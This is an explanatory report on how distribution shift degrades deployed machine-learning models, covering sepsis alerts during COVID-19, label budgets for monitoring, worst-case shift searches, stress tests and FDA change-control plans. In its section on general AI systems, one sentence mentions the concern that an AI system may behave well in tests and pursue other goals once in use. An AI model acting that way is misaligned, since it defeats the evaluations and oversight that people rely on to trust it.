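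Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, found a similar association in intensive care records from 2008 to 2019. The data fell into two clusters, before and after the hospital adopted a new system of diagnosis codes, and the clusters were significantly associated with changes in how well models trained on one year's data worked on another's. However, the association comes from essentially one event, and anything else that changed around the same time could have contributed. Part of the analysis also compared patients who died with those who survived, which requires labels.

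### Changed customers and broken pipelines

Even a harmful shift may not call for retraining. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* uses the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because users are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software failed to match some users with their listening records and entered zeros, and those users are no more likely to leave than before.

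The paper simulated both problems and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Importance weighting assumes that the mix of users has changed. Optimal transport, as used here, matches new records with old ones and assumes that only the way data are recorded has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
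|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption holds, and is worse than doing nothing when it doesn't. The paper's own method accounts for both kinds of change. It uses the pipeline's logs to find which step has failed and how often, then introduces the same fault into old, labelled data. It reweights those data to match the new users on the inputs the fault did not affect, and measures the model's performance on the result.

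On twelve TableShift tasks with simulated missing values, this method estimated F1 with an average error of 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. For the music service, the errors were 6.8, 9.9 and 11.2 points, respectively. These conditions favoured the method, because the researchers created the faults themselves and gave it information about which ones had occurred. The estimates got worse when the researchers withheld some of that information.

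The researchers also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring in which labels took 37 days to arrive. In the sixth week, a failure affected a substantial share of user profiles, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a change in how the service recorded payment methods would have helped most. The size of a fault was therefore a poor guide to how much fixing it would help. In the eighth week, the model's performance fell sharply as the share of users leaving nearly doubled, and the method missed the drop in performance. That drop was already in the data before the researchers added faults, and they did not establish its cause.

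### A shift that monitoring missed

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it seems reliable enough and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. The study measured coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with a target precision of 90%.

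In one experiment with requests to a virtual assistant, precision fell to 75.3% when the share of requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30%. Reweighting the calibration data to the known new proportions raised precision to 93.5%, but the model then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the researchers had to estimate the proportions, the model answered 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

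Another experiment turned some of the model's confident, correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. This is a concept shift, and reweighting the inputs cannot correct it. When it affected 5% of cases, new labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage. At 10%, no tested threshold met the target, so the model stopped answering.

A monitor meant to detect such changes raised an alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time when the concept shift was 2.5%. The monitor labelled 5% of traffic, but the paper does not make clear whether all 2,000 probes were labelled. If only 5% of them were, the monitor had about 100 labels, and a 2.5% shift would add only two or three errors among them, which would explain the low detection rate.

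### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use. The model scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis within six hours on a scale from 0 to 100, and the hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6. Three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 patient arrived, nurses were reporting too many alerts. Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's clinical AI committee, said the level of alerts "felt untenable" (quoted in Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

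Singh and colleagues later gave an explanation in a letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. A fever that had once suggested sepsis could now come from the virus, so the model raised spurious alerts.

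*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports alert counts from 24 hospitals in four health systems. The published data don't establish whether a shift was harmful.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Alerts as a share of patients | 9% | 21% |

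Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many low-risk patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the alert rate would be 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The remaining increase must come from other changes, but these could include more seriously ill patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures which alerts were correct.

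At the time, staff could see the number of alerts, the condition of their patients, and the arrival of a new disease that causes fever. This was enough for them to decide, without an error rate, that the alerts were doing more harm than good. Even accurate alerts can be disruptive when nurses have no time to respond, and the usual response to a sepsis alert assumes a bacterial infection. The letter recommends giving clinicians an easy way to report when a model's predictions conflict with their judgment, and having a committee that can act on those reports. In this case such reports led to a decision within weeks, but they work best for failures that staff can see. Staff would have complained less if the model had silently stopped detecting sepsis.

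The vendor has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The paper recommends that each institution test the model on its own patients because performance varied so much between institutions.

### How many labels are enough

Storkey advises developers to obtain some labelled data from deployment where they can. A random sample avoids the assumptions of the label-free methods, and it need not be large if the drop is large. Suppose a model was right 90% of the time before deployment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, a developer needs about

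[(1.645 √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 √(0.15 × 0.85)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250 labels.

Detecting a 10-point drop in performance takes about 70 labels, a 2.5-point drop about 950, and a 1-point drop about 5,700. These figures are for one planned check, and continuous monitoring needs more labels. The sample must also include cases that the model did not flag, or its misses will go undetected.

Checking each group of users separately multiplies the number of labelled answers needed. Priye and colleagues calculate that if a model's true error is 5%, it takes 179 labelled answers to have an 80% chance of certifying that the error is below 10%. Doing this for fifty groups at once, with the same overall risk of a wrong certificate, takes 450 answers per group, or 22,500 in total.

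## Choosing in advance which shifts to guard against

A model will have been making extra errors for a while by the time 250 labels are enough to reveal a five-point drop in accuracy, so protection has to start earlier. Someone has to choose which shifts to guard against, because robustness guarantees always cover a stated set of shifts, and training data from one or a few settings don't show how the next setting will differ.

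### Equal test scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can return many models that are about equally accurate on held-out training data. Those models may still behave very differently on other data. The coloured digits are a different problem, because the models most accurate in training had to use colour. In an underspecified problem, a model that would work in deployment may be among the most accurate, but so may models that would fail there, and the procedure returns one of them arbitrarily.

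One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, each infected person infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average. The number of infected people then grows at a rate of β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20. At the peak, about 6% of the population is infectious with the first pair of values and about 30% with the second. More early case counts can't show which pair is right, but a separate study of how long patients stay infectious could.

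D'Amour and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of new images (287 compared with 3,712) did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras, so a developer who looked only at the usual test results would have had no reason to prefer either, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth.

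Which shifts are harmful can depend on the particular model as well as the data. In a theoretical analysis of a simple neural network, D'Amour and colleagues showed that for each trained network, some small shift in the inputs can triple its error but barely affect another network trained in the same way on the same data. A developer should therefore test the exact model that will be released, and test again after retraining.

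### Asking people who know the setting

The easiest way to anticipate shifts is to ask people who know how the data are produced. In *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues give hospitals a checklist of 14 questions about changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. The table shows one question of each kind.

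| Kind of change | Question | What happened in the past |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Has the software that stores the records changed? | A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital switched systems |
| Population and setting | Is the model moving to a new kind of clinic? | A model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public one |
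| Behaviour | Do new incentives affect what staff record? | Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight after new US billing codes |

For most questions, the checklist suggests how a governance committee and frontline staff could notice the change and respond to it. It works best for scheduled changes. For example, US hospitals knew in advance that they would switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the next edition of the international disease codes. A study of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults later found that the prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by over 20% at the switch. Experts could have predicted the date, but probably not which categories would change this much.

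A causal graph helps experts work out which shifts to declare when they know about a planned change. Butler and colleagues consider a model that predicts lung cancer partly from weight loss. If a health service starts screening more people, it will find some cancers earlier, before patients have lost much weight. An expert who knows about the screening plan can trace its effect through the graph and declare weight loss mutable, even though the plan doesn't change how the hospital weighs people.

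Most of the checklist's examples are failures that have already happened, so it over-represents kinds of shift that have been published. It also doesn't estimate how likely each shift is or how much it would degrade a given model's performance. Butler and colleagues point out that some models are naturally robust to a variation that would make others fail, and that it may be unclear beforehand which models are robust.

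### What past variation reveals

Records from several sites or years can provide the shift sizes that experts can't, and they also show which shifts tend to occur together. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to identify skin conditions on cases from 17 sites in two US states, then tested it on cases from Colombia. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points.

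To find out what had changed, the researchers drew a graph in which age and sex affect the skin condition, and all three affect the photographs. For each variable, they weighted the two datasets so that its causes had the same distribution in both, then tested whether the variable still differed. They found that the Colombian patients were older, that three of the 27 categories of condition differed in frequency among people of the same age and sex, and that the photographs differed even after they accounted for age, sex and condition. Protecting the model against only one of these changes would have left it exposed to the other two.

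Such an analysis needs data from the new site, so it can guide the choice for the next site only if that site resembles those already studied. Suppose a developer has records from ten hospitals, none of which has a particular testing policy. If the hospitals are a random sample, up to 26% of all hospitals could still have that policy (the 95% upper limit). Developers usually work with whichever hospitals agree to share data, so the true percentage could be even higher.

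Separate datasets can also underrepresent the same groups. Patients with severe symptoms, for example, may be hard to recruit for any study (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021, *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*). A model could then pass a test on data from another country and still fail on severely ill patients everywhere.

### Searching for the worst shift

A developer who suspects that one variable will change, but doesn't know how, can search for the change that would do the most damage. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, do this with the original test data. The developer chooses mutable variables, w, and immutable ones, z, whose distribution must stay the same. The method then looks for the worst-performing fraction k of the cases:

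R(k) = max over h of E[h(w, z) μ(w, z)] / k,

subject to E[h(w, z)|z] = k for every z.

Here μ(w, z) is the model's average loss on cases with values w and z, and h(w, z), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of those cases that the search selects. The constraint makes the search select the same fraction of every kind of patient, so it can change who gets a blood test but not who is ill.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of patients have sepsis and that a model's errors depend on whether a doctor ordered a test.

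| Patients | Share tested | Error if tested | Error if not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Without sepsis | 20% | 30% | 5% |

The overall error is 10.9%. For k = 0.5, the search takes the worst half of each group. It selects all the untested patients with sepsis and all the tested patients without it, then fills the rest of each half with easier cases. In this sample, the error is 16.3% and doctors have tested 40% of both groups, so a test order no longer indicates whether a patient is ill.

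With many variables, nobody can read μ from a table, so Subbaswamy and colleagues train one model to predict the loss and another to find the cut-off for the worst cases. They then correct the result for errors in both models. Under the conditions they state, this gives valid confidence intervals.

The method was tried on a sepsis model from a hospital where doctors ordered a certain test for 11% of emergency patients. At a second hospital with similar patients, the figure was 23%. The search reached a 23% testing rate when it selected the worst 39% of cases at the first hospital, and the estimated accuracy on those cases was about the same as the model's real accuracy at the second. The match is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and the method gives only an upper limit on the damage from a shift of that size. The second hospital's doctors had no reason to choose the most harmful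 policy, so the close match may be partly luck.

The search also showed that the model would do worst where doctors test patients widely instead of selectively. A hospital can check how its doctors test before buying the model. Doubling the testing rate did little harm. A model trained to be stable to testing policies was significantly more accurate only when k was 0.1 or less, which is a fairly extreme shift.

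### Keeping the worst case plausible

The value of k is hard to choose. In the invented example, setting it to 0.2 gives an error of 31%, but only because doctors in that sample tested every patient without sepsis and none with it, which no hospital does. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object to this kind of result and let the developer limit the change in the mechanism directly. For a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a doctor orders a test, the developer adds an amount δ to its log-odds and sets a maximum size for δ. The developer can also use separate amounts for ill and healthy patients.

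For small changes, they approximate the new loss by

R(δ) ≈ R(0) + gδ + ½Hδ².

For a test that doctors order more or less often for everyone, g is the average covariance between the model's loss and the test order among patients with the same disease status. H is the same average covariance, but with the test order replaced by its squared deviation from its expected value. Both come from the original data, without reweighting.

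In the example, g is 0.030 and H is 0.024. Setting δ to 0.5 raises the testing rate from 70% to 79% for patients with sepsis and from 20% to 29% for the others. The formula predicts an error of 12.7%, which matches the exact value. For δ = 2 it predicts 21.7%, while the exact value is 20.3%, so the formula gets less accurate as the shift grows.

The formula matters more when many things can change at once. Thams and colleagues trained a classifier to tell men from women in computer-generated faces, and let 31 probabilities vary, such as the chance that an older woman is bald or a young woman wears lipstick. Their search found shifts within a fixed limit on the total change that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In one typical case, baldness among older women rose from 4.7% to 10.9% and lipstick among young women fell from 92.4% to 86.8%, with smaller changes in other probabilities.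 None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much.

They also ran the search with importance weights, which gave an estimated accuracy of 82.1% under the chosen shifts, but the actual accuracy was 88.9%. The search had apparently picked shifts whose estimated drop in accuracy was large by chance, which is a risk in any search for a maximum over noisy estimates.

Both methods reweight or extrapolate from cases in the original data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that data from an emergency department can't be used to estimate how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department. The relevant variable must also have been recorded. Thams and colleagues warn that a good worst-case result can give developers false confidence if they specified the wrong shifts.

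### Stress tests

When the data don't include a situation that worries a developer, the developer may be able to create or collect examples of it. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. One compares performance across groups, such as people with different skin types. Another measures average performance on data that differ in a chosen way, such as photographs with simulated snow. The third changes a single input and checks whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't.

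They used the last kind of stress test on BERT, a language model from 2018 that developers adapt to many tasks. They trained 100 versions, each from a different random starting point, to score how similar two sentences are. All the versions' scores agreed closely with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then had each version compare a sentence about a doctor walking with the same sentence about a man and about a woman, and did the same for other professions. In some versions, the gap between the two scores followed the real share of women in each profession fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.7, and in others only loosely, at 0.3. Developers can use this kind of stress test to pick a version that relies less on the stereotype, with no visible loss of ordinary accuracy.

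Developers can't rely on a few convenient tests to replace the rest. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Accuracy on one kind of damaged image had little relation to accuracy on another.

Simulated damage may also exaggerate a weakness. On ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs of objects in unusual positions and places, the standard deviation was only about twice that on ordinary photographs. It is safer to use artificial tests to find weaknesses and real data, where they exist, to judge how much those weaknesses matter.

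### Ranking the candidates

These sources usually produce more candidate shifts than a team can handle, so the team has to rank them. It can use experts and past records to estimate how likely each shift is, and searches and stress tests to estimate the damage. The easiest factor to measure is how much protection reduces the model's performance when there is no shift, because the team can compare the protected and unprotected models on held-out training data.

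The figures below are invented, and describe a hospital's sepsis model over one year. Damage is the error a shift would add to the model's predictions. Guarding against a shift also adds some error, whether or not the shift happens. Both are measured in percentage points. The net gain from guarding is the chance of the shift times the error avoided, minus the error that guarding adds.

| Shift | Chance | Error avoided if it happens | Cost of protection | Net gain | Break-even chance |
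|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New laboratory analyser | 80% | 3 | 0.1 | +2.3 | 3% |
| New test-ordering policy | 50% | 4 | 0.5 | +1.5 | 13% |
| Older patients | 90% | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | None |
| New disease that causes fever | 2% | 20 | 2 | −1.6 | 10% |

A shift toward older patients is the most likely, but it isn't worth guarding against because the model handles them almost as well as younger ones. The most damaging shift is the lowest priority because it is rare, and guarding against it would mean never using temperature as an input.

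Nobody will know the chances precisely, so the last column gives the break-even chance, above which protection is worthwhile. Experts may find it easier to say whether a new analyser is more than 3% likely than to estimate its exact chance. The decision also depends on how much harm an error does. If each error during an epidemic did five times as much harm as usual, the break-even chance for the new disease would fall to 2%, and protecting against it would be about as good as not doing so.

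A table like this treats the shifts as separate, which can mislead when several happen at once, as the three changes did for the skin model. It also leaves out easier responses. For example, a hospital that won't give up temperature as an input can still agree beforehand who may switch the model off.

### Why not guard against everything

A model that relies on a clue can't be immune to every change in what the clue means. Suppose half of all cases are positive, and a model takes a majority vote of five clues, each right 80% of the time and independent of the others among cases with the same label. The model is right 94% of the time. If the developer drops two clues because their meanings might change, accuracy falls to 90%. Dropping four leaves 80%, and dropping all five leaves 50%.

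If one clue reverses completely, so that it is wrong 80% of the time, the five-clue model is still right 85% of the time, which is more often than the model that kept only one reliable clue. Enlarging the set of shifts can never lower the best achievable worst-case loss, because every shift in the old set is still in the new one. Guarding against more shifts hurt performance in the three-hospital test, where I-SPEC's most cautious model ranked patients worse than an ordinarily trained model did at every hospital.

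The method of protection matters too, because some methods can make predictions worse. Dockès and colleagues predicted whether people in a large British health study smoked, training on 90,000 participants and testing on groups with different ages. Weighting the training data to match the new ages helped a simple linear model but harmed a flexible one, which didn't need it. Removing the effect of age from the inputs made predictions worse in every case they tried, including those where age had shifted. They recommend collecting large, varied datasets instead, which costs money but doesn't reduce accuracy.

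### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, so a manufacturer retraining a model after a shift might have to submit a new application for each significant change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the manufacturer submit a plan for such changes with its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again.

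The current version dates from August 2025 and succeeds the FDA's version of December 2024. It recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the method for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

For example, a company could plan to retrain its X-ray software whenever a hospital buys a new type of scanner, and state how accurate the new version must be before release. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission. A company can therefore respond immediately to a shift it planned for, but may have to wait for a review if the remedy falls outside the plan.

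However, the plan lists changes to the software rather than changes in the world, so a company can have an approved plan without ever having searched for the shifts that would hurt its model most. The FDA funded the work by Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria on such searches.

Other countries may adopt similar plans. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), an international forum of device regulators has issued guidance on such plans for software, aiming to harmonise the rules.

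The FDA's broader advice is less settled. Its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life is still not final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency seems well aware that its guidance has a gap to fill. *How to Measure Performance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a summary of another FDA request for comments by the law firm Knobbe Martens, says that current evaluation methods are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing real-world conditions.

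### General AI systems

A sepsis model has a short list of inputs and one label, so a team can go through its mechanisms one by one. A general language model accepts any text and does many tasks, so its possible shifts are much harder to list.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) try to structure such a list in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*. They sort shifts by cause into selection bias, misleading correlations and changes in label frequencies, and link each cause to particular safety problems. Some links are practical, because a method for handling the shift also helps with the safety problem, while others are mathematical, because the two problems have the same form. For instance, researchers with little computing power may want a model trained on a small part of a dataset to perform well on all of it. This is covariate shift in reverse, since the researchers themselves create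 the difference between the two sets of inputs, so methods for one problem may carry over to the other.

This helps a developer see what else an identified shift might affect, but it doesn't predict which shifts will happen. Its idea of safety is also unusual, covering security, fairness, trustworthiness and "democracy", by which Liu and colleagues mean wider access to AI research. Many safety researchers worry more about an AI system that behaves well in tests but pursues other goals once in use, and the four areas don't directly include that.

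Other recent methods predict damage once we know something about the shift. Mishra and Liu's 2025 error bound requires unlabelled inputs from deployment, and the 2026 method for the music service requires logs that show which step failed. I found no method from 2025 or 2026 that uses training data alone to reliably predict which harmful shifts a model will encounter.

### Shifts that nobody foresaw

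A sceptic can argue that the worst shifts are the ones no list contains. Google Flu Trends, which estimated how much flu there was in the United States, relied heavily on the usual winter pattern and completely missed the H1N1 pandemic, which arrived out of season. Finlayson and colleagues include this case in their checklist under unexpected events, for which they advise monitoring performance, listening to clinicians and being ready to switch the model off. Some shifts could not be listed in advance however much planning was done because, as Butler and colleagues note, their causes are unobservable or undocumented.

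A developer can sometimes prepare for a shift without foreseeing its cause. Few hospitals in 2019 expected a coronavirus, but a team could still have asked how its sepsis model would perform if fever became a weaker sign of bacterial infection. Hospital records already contained many feverish patients without sepsis, so a worst-case search could have estimated the effect. A team also has far fewer mechanisms to consider than events that might disturb them. The approach fails when the data contain nothing like the new situation, or when several mechanisms change together in a way the team didn't try.

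Monitoring can catch some of the shifts a team hasn't guarded against, and it works better when the team has predicted where problems are likely. For example, a hospital that expects its testing policy to change can label extra cases from patients who had the test, while still labelling a random sample of everyone else to detect problems it didn't anticipate.
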